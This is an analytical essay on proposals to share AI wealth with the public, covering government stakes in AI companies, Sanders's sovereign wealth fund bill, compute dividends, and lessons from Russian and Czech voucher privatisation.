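In April OpenAI published a policy paper that proposed a public wealth fund. The fund would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", with returns "distributed directly to citizens", as quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

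In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, worth $42.6 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. The government would hold the shares through a new public fund and pay no cash for them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that none of the others had agreed and that a deal might need an act of Congress.

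Trump had already told reporters in June that companies could give "pieces" to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". He has talked about voluntary stakes, whereas Sanders would make them compulsory.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time tax on any company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment inside them, or advanced robots. The company would pay by issuing new shares until the government owned half of it. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more. A seven-member commission would hold the shares, vote them and choose directors. Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value on payments to residents or on services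 such as health care and housing.

The bill went to committee the day Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reported that the White House had published no details of its own idea as of July. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described a government fund as an idea in circulation.

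### Where the $1,000 would come from

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million residents. The table compares this payment with OpenAI's offer, both if OpenAI alone gave 5% and if every company covered by the bill did.

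| | OpenAI gives 5% | All give 5% | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund | $42.6 billion | $700 billion | $7 trillion |
| Value per resident | $125 | $2,060 | $20,600 |
| Yearly payment per resident at 5% | $6 | $103 | $1,030 |
| Yearly payment per resident at 1% | $1 | $21 | $206 |

The last row is included because a fund can spend only cash. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. The fund would own half the shares, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. That is nearly all the $740 billion that the five largest technology companies now earn before tax. Large technology companies usually pay dividends of less than 1% of their market value. At that rate, each resident would receive at most about $200 a year.

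The fund could raise more money by selling shares, but this would reduce its votes. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell them, although the bill's text says only that no payout shall require a sale.

Companies can also return cash by buying back shares, which pays only the owners who sell. A board that wanted to keep money from the fund could stop paying dividends and buy back shares instead. The fund would then own a larger percentage of the company without receiving more income. The fund could probably stop this by replacing the directors, because many shareholders never vote, so half of all votes would usually be a majority of those cast.

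Even then, Congress would have to approve the payment every year, and it could spend all the money on services instead. Alaska's dividend has been in a similar position since 2017, although Alaska does have a formula for what residents should get.

### Profits that stay inside the company

Shares have a large advantage over a tax on profits. If a company books $10 billion of profit in Ireland instead of California, the American government may lose the tax on it, but a shareholder with 5% of the parent company still owns 5% of that profit. The government also doesn't have to argue about what counts as a windfall. As with a windfall clause paid in shares, a company that cheated the public fund would have to cheat its private investors too.

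This advantage applies only to profits earned by the company whose shares the public holds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft combine AI with other businesses, and Sanders's bill gives them 90 days to split the two into companies with separate owners, officers and directors. Suppose Alphabet's search engine gains $50 billion a year from an AI model. Before the split, Alphabet could arrange a long contract under which the search business pays only $10 billion a year for the model. The search business would keep the other $40 billion, and its shareholders would own all of it. If the AI company had charged the full price, they would have owned only half of that $40 billion, so the contract would be worth $20 billion a year to them.

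Even an honest company would find the split hard to make. A memory-chip maker would have to separate the chips it sells to AI data centres from those it sells to phone makers. The bill also bars entities in other lines of business from holding an AI company, which would apparently force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI.

### Staying small, splitting up or moving abroad

A company would owe nothing until its AI sales passed $200 million, when it would owe half its shares. If investors valued it at 20 times its sales, its owners' stake would fall from about $4 billion to about $2 billion at that threshold, and sales would have to reach about $400 million before the stake recovered its value. A start-up near the threshold that expected to grow tenfold would still gain by growing and paying the tax, but one that expected to grow by half would do better to turn customers away and stay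 below the threshold.

Its owners could also sell it for cash to a large AI company that has already paid the tax. The buyer's private shareholders and the public fund would split the cost of the purchase and the profits from it, so the tax gives the buyer no reason to offer less than the full $4 billion. The founders would then avoid the tax. Fair competition is one of the commission's official goals, but the bill would reward small AI companies for selling themselves to large ones.

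The bill does more to prevent splitting. It combines the sales of companies under common control, using a test the tax code already applies to employers. Companies generally meet that test if one parent owns more than half of each, or if five or fewer people together do. A firm with thousands of small shareholders could therefore split into independent companies whose sales would not be combined, but a firm with $20 billion of AI sales would need more than 100 of them, each paying for its own models. Customers would have to report large purchases of AI to the tax authorities, so sales would be hard to hide. A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%.

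Moving the head office abroad would not avoid the bill either. The bill would still treat a company as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of the new foreign parent, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income. A company with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt, but few American AI companies would qualify.

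These rules apply to companies that leave. They don't cover founders who start their next company in London or Singapore, or investors who back a foreign rival. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI work offshore, which seems most likely to happen with new companies.

### A one-time tax

A capital levy is a one-time tax on existing wealth. Like the implicit levy in a new consumption tax, it avoids discouraging investment only if owners didn't expect it and don't expect another.

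Suppose an investor needs to have $110 next year for every $100 invested now, and a data centre that costs $100 will be worth $130. If the investor sees a chance c that the government will take half, the expected value is

130 × (1 − c/2)

This is at least $110 as long as c is below about 31%. For a data centre that will be worth only $115, the limit is about 9%. A government that had just taken half of an industry would struggle to persuade investors that the chance was so low. Once the data centres existed, it would also have the incentive that Kydland and Prescott described for patents.

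The economic historian Barry Eichengreen studied past levies in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1990). After the First World War, several European governments considered levies to pay off their war debts, and those that tried one mostly raised little. Democracies have to debate a levy before passing it, and owners use that time to move or hide their wealth. Germany's 1919 levy let people pay in instalments over decades, and inflation soon made these nearly worthless. The main success was in Japan after the Second World War, where rates reached 90% on the largest fortunes. Japan was under American occupation, and the owners had little political power to resist.

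Sanders's tax avoids two of the old problems. Inflation does not erode shares as it erodes fixed instalments, and nobody has to sell anything to pay. But owners would still have time to prepare, because the tax would start 90 days after the bill became law. Before then, a company worth $1 trillion could borrow $200 billion and pay it to its shareholders as a dividend. The company would then be worth $800 billion. Shareholders would keep half of that plus the dividend, leaving them with $600 billion instead of $500 billion. The bill disregards share buybacks when calculating how many shares a company owes, but it has no such rule for dividends.

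The tax would also recur. New companies would owe it when they passed $200 million in sales, so people investing in start-ups would always face a 50% tax if their company grew that large. Companies that had already paid would owe it again on every new share they issued, including shares for employees.

The second charge would make raising money expensive for existing shareholders. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after paying the tax, and its private shareholders and the fund each own half. It raises $100 billion from new investors and builds data centres worth exactly that, which makes the company worth $1.1 trillion. The fund must still own half, or $550 billion, and the new investors own the $100 billion they paid for. The old shareholders are left with $450 billion, a loss of $50 billion on a sound investment. They would break even only if each new dollar created $2 of value.

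A company can avoid the tax by borrowing or by reinvesting profits, which NVIDIA could do easily. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on selling new shares, so to avoid it they would need to borrow far more or grow more slowly. The tax would therefore most burden the companies trying to catch up with the richest ones.

The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill's constitutionality. The bill calls the tax an excise on an activity, probably because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population.

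### What a company buys with 5%

OpenAI's shareholders would gain by giving away $42.6 billion only if they got something worth more in return. The *FT* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to "clear political obstacles". Six days before the report, OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic had just spent most of June with two of its models switched off under American export controls.

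A company that gives up 5% of its shares might gain protection from a much larger levy. This is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of losing 50% by more than about 10 percentage points. Protection from regulation may be worth more. If delays and export controls could reduce the company's value by a fifth, giving up the shares is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that loss by at least 25 percentage points. Lenders might also assume that the government would rescue a company it partly owned. If this lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by one percentage point, the company would save $1 billion a year.

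Prospect suggests that such a fund may be best understood as a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". A gift can win favours for the giver even when it benefits the public, though "bribe" is a poor word for it if the public really receives the shares.

The nearest precedent is the US government's stake in Intel, the chipmaker. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake at $20.47 a share, in exchange for subsidies that the government had mostly promised it already. Trump then praised Tan, who kept his job. Existing shareholders gave up part of the company, and Intel received the subsidies sooner.

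But the company couldn't enforce the government's side of such a bargain. It would hand over its shares at once, while the goodwill it got in return would last only as long as the officials it had pleased stayed in office. A later president could ignore the gift or ask for another 5%, knowing that the company had agreed once before.

Altman's condition that every leading company join works like the assurance contract in the windfall model. If OpenAI gave shares alone, its rivals would benefit from any general goodwill towards the industry without giving anything, whereas no company would fall behind if all of them gave. But a rival worth $3 trillion would have to give up $150 billion, more than three times as much as OpenAI, and much of that value would come from businesses unrelated to AI. The condition also lets OpenAI make the offer at little risk, since it would give up nothing if the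 others refused.

A shared owner might also make the race between AI companies safer, because part of the prize would go to the public whichever company won. In the earlier example, assuming the same modest dislike of giving the money away, public ownership of half of each company would raise the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.68, while a 5% stake would raise it only to 0.41. Neither arrangement would include Chinese competitors.

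### When the owner is also the regulator

Critics on the left and right both object that a government with shares in AI companies would go easy on them. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (Schneier on Security), argues that the fund's managers would support NVIDIA's chip sales as eagerly as its private investors do. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) fears that the government would never let the companies fail. The bill forbids spending the fund's money on bailouts, but Congress could pay for them with other money.

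A larger public stake would make this temptation stronger. Suppose a new safety rule would cut the value of AI companies by 10%. Under Sanders's bill, the fund would lose $700 billion, and if it were paying out the full 5% a year, each resident would receive about $100 less annually. If the fund held only 5% stakes, each resident would lose about $10 a year, which few voters would notice. The total loss to shareholders would be the same whoever owned the shares, but public ownership would add millions of voters to the people who feel it, including many the rule would protect.

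Governments already have a financial interest in every profitable company they tax. At a 21% corporate tax rate, a dollar of lost profit costs the US Treasury 21 cents, about four times what it would lose on a 5% stake. Yet the American government regulates banks, airlines and drug companies, sometimes harshly.

Tobacco is a more revealing test, because public income depends so directly on sales. In a 1998 settlement, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to pay most states every year, with smaller payments when they sell fewer cigarettes. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states, and the attorneys general of more than 30 states asked the court to reduce the bond. But states also kept raising cigarette taxes and banning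 smoking at work, and sales kept falling. The money led them to protect the company's survival more than its sales. A state that owned AI shares might likewise accept rules that reduce the companies' profits but resist a lawsuit that could ruin one.

Outright public ownership has a worse record. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities subject to the same American environmental laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators punished them less. Many of the public facilities belonged to cities, where a fine would have fallen on local taxpayers, so the finding is more relevant to Sanders's 50% stake than to Altman's 5%.

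The United States already has a sharper conflict of interest than either proposal would create. In 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The government receives $1.5 billion for every $10 billion of sales, which gives officials an incentive to approve sales that export controls exist to limit. A stake in OpenAI would give the government a similar financial interest in decisions about whether to hold back the company's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

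Partial ownership of the industry could also make the government too strict with the companies it doesn't own. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would gain from a rule that hurt only Anthropic. Equal stakes in all the companies would remove this incentive but give the government a reason to discourage competition. If one company cut its prices and gained $4 billion of profit while its rival lost $6 billion, customers would benefit, but a fund that owned half of both companies would be $1 billion worse off. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same goals.

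### Ways to keep the two roles apart

The government could take shares without votes. At Intel it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Such limits make it harder for politicians to run the company but leave them just as much reason to protect the share price. Giving up votes would also defeat much of Sanders's purpose, since he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI. Intel warned investors that even a passive government stake could hurt its sales abroad, which make up about three-quarters of its revenue.

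Sanders prefers a powerful independent commission. Presidents would choose its members from lists provided by the leaders of the Senate and House, with no more than four from one party. Members would serve for five years, own no AI shares, publish their votes and not work for AI companies for five years after leaving. These rules are stricter than those for most regulators. But four people could direct half the votes in companies worth about $14 trillion, so their seats would be extremely valuable to any president or industry.

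The bill lets a president dismiss commission members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions with similar protections, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals take effect while the cases continued. The commission's independence might therefore depend on who was president.

The government's existing portfolio has even less supervision. Fortune (2026) compares it with the rescue fund that Congress created during the 2008 financial crisis, which had its own inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. The company stakes the Trump administration has collected have none of these. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House official, has called them "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

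Putting the shares into people's own accounts would take them out of officials' control. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* describes a report that officials had considered placing AI shares in Trump accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A politician who wanted the money back would have to take it from named individuals. But the owners would still be voters who benefit from high share prices, and some would sell early. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a privatisation voucher. Many people sold theirs for a few dollars, and company managers and investors ended up with much of the country's industry. Locking the accounts for some years, as Trump accounts are locked until the child turns 18, would help prevent early sales.

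A government could also buy shares at the market price, as Britain plans to do with a £500 million fund for AI start-ups. Investors don't have to give anything up, so companies have good reason to take part. But taxpayers have to provide the money and could lose it, a concern that Fortune (2026) raises about public stakes.

### Support for a public stake

The best argument for owning shares is that they pay more when people need the money more. Prospect objects that American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so a fund would soon be too small to replace lost wages. If AI eliminated a tenth of those wages, workers would lose $1.2 trillion a year, and Sanders's full payment of $350 billion would replace only 29% of that. But much of the lost pay might turn into AI companies' profits. If all of it did, a 50% stake would entitle the public to $600 billion a year, and a 5% stake to $60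 billion.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather regulate AI companies the way governments regulate airlines and drug companies. Regulation can stop a company from doing harm without giving the government a financial stake in the company's growth. But it does not give people an income, and a country could have both regulation and public shares.

Polls suggest that a majority of American workers support some kind of public AI fund or dividend, according to the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford. A fund that sends people money and charges them nothing is easy to support in a poll, but few of those workers would base their vote on it or campaign for it. The companies that would lose half their shares would fight it much harder. Sanders said that the companies' ability to spend money against opponents in elections already makes it harder to talk to their executives.

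## Compute dividends

Public shares would give people a claim on AI companies' earnings, while a compute dividend would give them computing power. In May 2024 Sam Altman told the All-In podcast that the future might look "more like Universal Basic Compute than Universal Basic Income", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. He suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power for GPT-7, a model that was still far off, and letting them use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research.

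Altman has restated the idea several times since. eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* describes a 2025 version in which everyone on Earth would receive an equal share of some of the world's AI capacity. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes his figure of one trillion tokens per person, which people could trade, pool or sell. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that he now prefers universal basic compute to a fixed cash payment. Weeks' *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him widening the proposal to "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities".

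Nobody could supply a trillion tokens to every person today. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that AI data centres in the United States could produce at most 225,000 tokens a day for each person on Earth, or about 82 million a year. The United States hosts at least half of the world's AI computing power, so the world could produce at most about 164 million a year for each person. At that rate, producing a trillion tokens for everyone would take about 6,000 years. If a million tokens sold for $1, an equal share of the world's capacity would be worth at most about $164 a year.

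The AI companies' budgets lead to a similar answer. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic stopped training models and serving customers and divided all that compute among US residents, each would get about $118 worth a year. A compute dividend would matter only if it grew, which depends on exactly what the company promises.

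### A fixed amount or a fixed share

A company could promise each person a fixed amount of AI use, such as a million tokens a month, or a fixed share of its capacity. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a token allotment worth $1,000 today would cost about $77 to supply next year and $6 the year after. It would still produce the same answers, but next year it would save its owner only $77, because anyone could buy those answers for that price.

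The estimate comes from tests in mathematics, science and games, and prices for everyday work may fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the cost of a unit of intelligence more than tenfold a year for five years, according to Fortune (2025).

The value of a fixed share is the percentage times total capacity times the rent per unit of capacity. Epoch AI found that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows the dollar value of allotments that start at $1,000, if this growth continues and the rent per unit halves every year.

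| Promise | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount, price falls 13-fold a year | 1,000 | 77 | 6 | 0.46 |
| Fixed amount, price falls 5-fold a year | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Fixed share of capacity | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,690 | 2,197 |

The newest AI loses value fastest. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. So a promise of a fixed amount of usage of the best current model is generous for only a few months after the announcement.

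That makes the promise easy to keep after the first year. Giving every US resident a $1,000 allotment would cost $340 billion in the first year, which no AI company could afford, but $26 billion in the second and $2 billion in the third. Under the earlier formula, a promise is self-enforcing up to $45 billion a year if the penalty for default is $100 billion. A provider that survived the first year would therefore keep providing the allotment, because its goodwill would soon be worth more than the tokens.

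A fixed share of compute stays valuable, so the provider has more to gain by escaping the promise. It also takes more from the company's owners than the same percentage of stock would. Suppose a company sells $100 billion of AI use a year and makes a profit of $20 billion. Giving away 5% of its capacity costs it $5 billion in sales but saves nothing on chips or electricity, so its profit falls by a quarter. Giving away 5% of its shares would reduce the other owners' profit by only 5%. The compute claim has one advantage for recipients, which is that a company reporting no profit would still owe them a share of its data centres' capacity.

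Growiec and colleagues give a further reason to prefer a share of hardware to a claim on tokens. They expect computers and robots to earn nearly all the income of an automated economy, and software's part of that income to shrink towards zero because software is easy to copy. A claim on tokens would be tied to software's part.

### Old models and slow queues

A provider that owes each person a million tokens a month can choose which tokens to supply. If its best model costs $10 per million tokens to run and a year-old counterpart costs 77 cents, using the older one for 340 million people saves about $38 billion a year. The provider could also serve recipients after paying customers, so that their answers slow down at busy times of day. Few people would notice, because a user who gets a mediocre answer can't tell whether the question was hard or the model was old. Providers already send easy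 questions to cheaper models.

A company that promises a share of its computing capacity could also give less than the promise implies. Epoch AI's figures show that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips suit that work better. A company that owed 1% of its raw compute could meet its obligation by handing over its oldest chips, and recipients would get much less than 1% of its capacity to run agents. It could also count most of its chips as reserved for training new models and owe only 1% of the rest.

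A contract could require that recipients get the best model on public sale, at the same speed as paying customers. Inspectors could check this by sending questions from ordinary recipients' accounts, which the company couldn't pick out for special treatment. But someone would have to pay the inspectors and act on their reports, and a company that gives compute away voluntarily could end the scheme.

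In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier (2026), who directs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, proposes that Congress set up an AI Access Fund to buy AI use in bulk and give every American a monthly token allotment to spend with any certified provider. He objects to Altman's version because a single private company would control everyone's access. He would rely on competition, since a provider that serves recipients badly loses their business if they can leave.

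Providers would gladly join Frazier's plan, since the government would be paying them. But they could inflate the bill by reporting too many tokens or by giving long answers to short questions. A token tax creates the opposite incentive, to report too few. Certified providers would also lobby over who else gets a certificate.

The money would depend on Congress. Frazier suggests a charge on the revenue of large AI developers, or redirecting the Universal Service Fund, which collects fees from phone companies to subsidise phone and internet service. That fund spends roughly $8 billion a year, so even if Congress took all of it from rural broadband, schools and libraries, each resident would get about $2 of AI use a month. A closely related subsidy, the Affordable Connectivity Program, took up to $30 a month off the internet bills of 23 million households. It ended in 2024 when Congress let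 the money run out, even though internet companies wanted it to continue.

### If people can sell

Altman's version lets people sell their compute. Suppose each person's monthly allotment has a market price of $20. Someone who never uses AI can sell it for $20. A programmer who would have spent $200 on AI can use the allotment and spend $180 instead, saving $20. If resale is free and easy, the allotment is worth the same to everyone as $20 in cash. The compute ends up with whoever would have bought it anyway, mostly businesses.

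The cheque would be better for most people, because selling an allotment has costs. A broker might offer $12 for an allotment worth $20, and many people would accept rather than look for a better price. A broker that bought 50 million allotments that way would make $400 million a month. Competition between brokers would narrow the gap, unless a few of them controlled the main trading apps. The provider is the most natural buyer. When chips are scarce, it could pay people $12 for capacity that it then sells for $20, and so settle its promise for 60 cents on the dollar.

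Selling a month's allotment does little lasting harm because another arrives the next month, but selling the right to all future allotments is more dangerous. A right worth $240 a year is worth $2,400 at a 10% discount rate, but a family facing eviction might take $300 for it. Growiec and colleagues warn that capital given to everyone must not be transferable, because otherwise its effect on inequality would collapse. A law could let people sell each month's compute but make any contract to sell later months' compute unenforceable, much as American law stops people from signing away future Social Security payments.

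### Russia's vouchers, 1992–1994

Russia ran the largest experiment in giving a whole population a tradable claim on productive assets. From October 1992, every citizen, including children, could collect a privatisation voucher for a fee of 25 roubles. About 148 million people qualified, and nearly all collected one. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, then between $30 and $40, or roughly a month's pay. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, said a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars.

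People could bid with their vouchers for shares in a company, use them to buy into their own workplace, hand them to an investment fund or sell them for cash. Kiosks and street traders bought the vouchers, and the price fell to around $5 in 1993. More than 600 funds collected about 45 million vouchers, nearly a third of the total. Many funds paid almost nothing, and some disappeared.

Large buyers did very well. In *Red Notice* (2015), the investor Bill Browder recalls calculating, as a banker at Salomon Brothers, that all 148 million vouchers, at $20 each, would cost about $3 billion and buy roughly 30% of Russian industry. That valued the whole of Russian industry at $10 billion, including some of the largest oil and gas reserves in the world. The bank spent $25 million, and its holdings were soon worth $125 million.

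Selling too cheaply explains only part of the result. Before the auctions began, the government had agreed to let managers and workers buy 51% of the voting shares in their own companies, at a price based on accounts from before most of the inflation. Nearly three-quarters of companies chose this option. By the end of the programme in mid-1994, insiders held around two-thirds of the shares in the average privatised company, and managers later bought out many of their workers. A citizen who kept the voucher and invested it sensibly would usually have owned a very small share of a company that others controlled.

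The most famous fortunes came later, through deals that did not involve vouchers. In 1995 the state gave a few banks stakes in companies such as the oil producer Yukos and the metals producer Norilsk Nickel as security for loans that it never repaid.

Economists still disagree about whether the programme was a mistake. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised the government, argued in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that managers already controlled the factories and could have blocked any plan that gave them less. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova (2000), two of whom had also worked on the reforms, replied that without working courts and protection for small shareholders, the new controllers had more to gain by stripping companies' assets than by running the companies. Evidence on productivity favours the critics, at least for Russia. J. David Brown, John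 Earle and Álmos Telegdy (2006) found that privatisation to domestic owners raised productivity by about 15% in Romania and lowered it by about 3% in Russia.

The Russian case suggests that the most important thing to examine in a compute dividend is what insiders keep before anyone receives an allotment. If a company reserves its best models and most of its chips for itself, recipients are like the Russians who could bid only for what the managers had left. A monthly allotment does have an advantage over a voucher, which people could sell only once, because someone who sells one month's allotment for too little can learn from the mistake before selling the next.

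### If people cannot sell

People could lose control of their compute even if they were barred from selling it. Czechoslovakia issued privatisation vouchers in their owners' names and banned their sale, but investment funds still gathered about 70% of the voucher points in the first round by asking people to invest through them. The best-known fund promised to pay back ten times the price of a voucher book after a year. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, later left the country, and a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence.

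A ban on resale also produces waste. If each US resident received $20 of compute a month and 40% of it went unused, about $33 billion a year of promised benefit would reach nobody. A company that made the promise would save that money, just as shops profit from gift cards that people forget. Providers would therefore probably prefer a ban, and they could defend it as a safeguard against exploitation.

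People also break such bans. In interviews for a 2002 study by the economist Diane Whitmore, American food stamp recipients who sold their stamps illegally reported getting less than two-thirds of face value. The government estimates that shops buy only 1% to 2% of the stamps, but most recipients would spend the value of their stamps on food anyway, whereas many people have no use for $20 of AI a month. AI use is also easier to pass on than groceries, because a person can lend a password, or run a stranger's task and email back the result. To stop this, a provider would have to monitor what people ask for and why, which most users would dislike more than the fraud.

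Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan that avoids the problem by handing out money instead of compute. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen et al., 2026) proposes that countries cap the production of AI chips and robots, auction permits to build them and pay the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before building anything, so they couldn't avoid paying by hiding profits later. But countries would have to agree on the cap, and each government would earn more by selling a few more permits than it had promised.

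### When goods beat money

Economists usually start from the view that cash is better for the recipient, who can always use it to buy the good, but they have found several exceptions. Martin Weitzman (1977) asked whether a market or an equal ration does better at getting a scarce good to those who need it most. Suppose Ana needs 12 hours of a service and Ben needs 8, with 20 hours to share. Ben is richer, so at the market price he buys 14 hours and Ana buys 6. Each ends up 6 hours away from what they need, whereas an equal ration of 10 hours would leave each only 2 hours away. Now suppose Ana needs 18 hours and Ben needs 2, and Ben's wealth again gets him 6 hours more than he needs. The market still leaves each of them 6 hours away, but an equal ration would leave them 8 hours away. Rationing works best when people have similar needs but very different incomes.

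People need fairly similar amounts of flour or vaccines, but their needs for compute vary enormously. A programmer who runs agents all night can use thousands of times as many tokens as someone who asks for a recipe. An equal allotment with no resale would give most people too much and a few people far too little. Weitzman's argument also assumes that nobody resells their ration.

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser (1982) showed that an inconvenient benefit can reach the poor better than cash when officials can't observe who is poor. Suppose a free meal is worth $8 and takes an hour of queuing. Someone whose time is worth $5 an hour will queue, but someone whose time is worth $40 an hour will not. The queue wastes time, but it keeps the rich from claiming the meal. Compute would instead favor the rich. Frazier cites reporting that people in affluent areas already use AI more, so they would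 gain more from an allotment they had to use themselves.

In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (2024), Mohammad Akbarpour, Piotr Dworczak and Scott Kominers study a similar problem for goods of varying quality, such as public housing. They find that prices below the market level make sense when people's willingness to pay reveals a good deal about how much they need help. Everyone needs a home, so a person who accepts a much worse flat to save a little rent is probably poor. Willingness to pay for AI reveals less, because a person who won't pay $20 for it might be poor or might be rich and have no use for it.

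Giving people goods can also be better than giving them cash when supply is limited, because cash may only raise the price. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran (2019) compared Mexican villages that received boxes of food with villages that received cash, and found that food prices were about 4% lower in the villages that received boxes. Although AI chips are scarce now, cash payments would hardly affect the price of AI, because recipients would spend most of the money on rent and groceries. Vouchers that people could spend only on AI would raise that price, which would benefit the companies selling it.

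Frazier's argument for compute is strongest for particular uses, such as legal help in eviction cases. Landlords hire lawyers for these cases, but most tenants don't. He cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' answers 75% of the time. Free AI help for tenants facing eviction would go to people with similar and urgent needs, and a tenant could hardly sell advice about her own lease. Such help looks more like legal aid than a dividend, and it would cost far less than a compute allotment for everyone.

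In-kind programmes can have a political advantage because their suppliers defend them. Food stamps have been in the same law as American farm subsidies since 1973, which gives legislators from farming states a reason to vote for food stamps. An AI voucher would give the country's richest companies a similar reason to defend its budget. Such support can fail, as the end of the broadband subsidy shows. Where it succeeds, the suppliers will want to shape the programme, and they would rather see a dollar spent on tokens than paid out in cash, even if recipients preferred cash.

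### Compute by application

Governments that give out compute today ask people to apply for it. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation, and by mid-2025 had supplied more than 400 research teams with computing time, data and models. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA chips, in July 2025, and researchers compete for time on it. If Britain divided the machine's time equally, each resident would get about 41 minutes a year on one chip. By late 2025, India offered approved start-ups, researchers and students about 38,000 chips at a subsidised price averaging 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

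Allocation by application suits a good that a few people need in large amounts. Writing a proposal is also the kind of burden Nichols and Zeckhauser described, because it is little trouble for someone with a serious project but discourages people who only want compute to sell. Officials can check that the teams behind a few hundred projects use the compute themselves, but they couldn't do this for 340 million accounts.

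The risk is that influence determines who gets the money. Reviewers tend to know and trust established universities, and the companies that donate resources have their own interests. NVIDIA offered the American pilot $30 million of computing and support, and Microsoft offered $20 million of credits for its cloud service. Both companies benefit when researchers learn to use their systems, and both can stop contributing when the contributions no longer pay for themselves.

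The sums are still small. In 2023 a federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build the full American resource, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to operate it. Divided equally, the $2.6 billion would give each US resident about $1.27 a year, or each of 5,000 research projects about $87,000 a year.

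## Would payments last if most people's work were no longer needed?

A basic income, a public fund and a compute dividend would all need a government to keep paying for them, or at least protecting them, for decades. Governments today have practical reasons to keep their people reasonably content, because people pay most of the taxes, do nearly all the work, and staff the army and the police. If AI systems did most of this instead, a government could probably afford a basic income more easily than it can now, but it would lose much less by stopping the payments.

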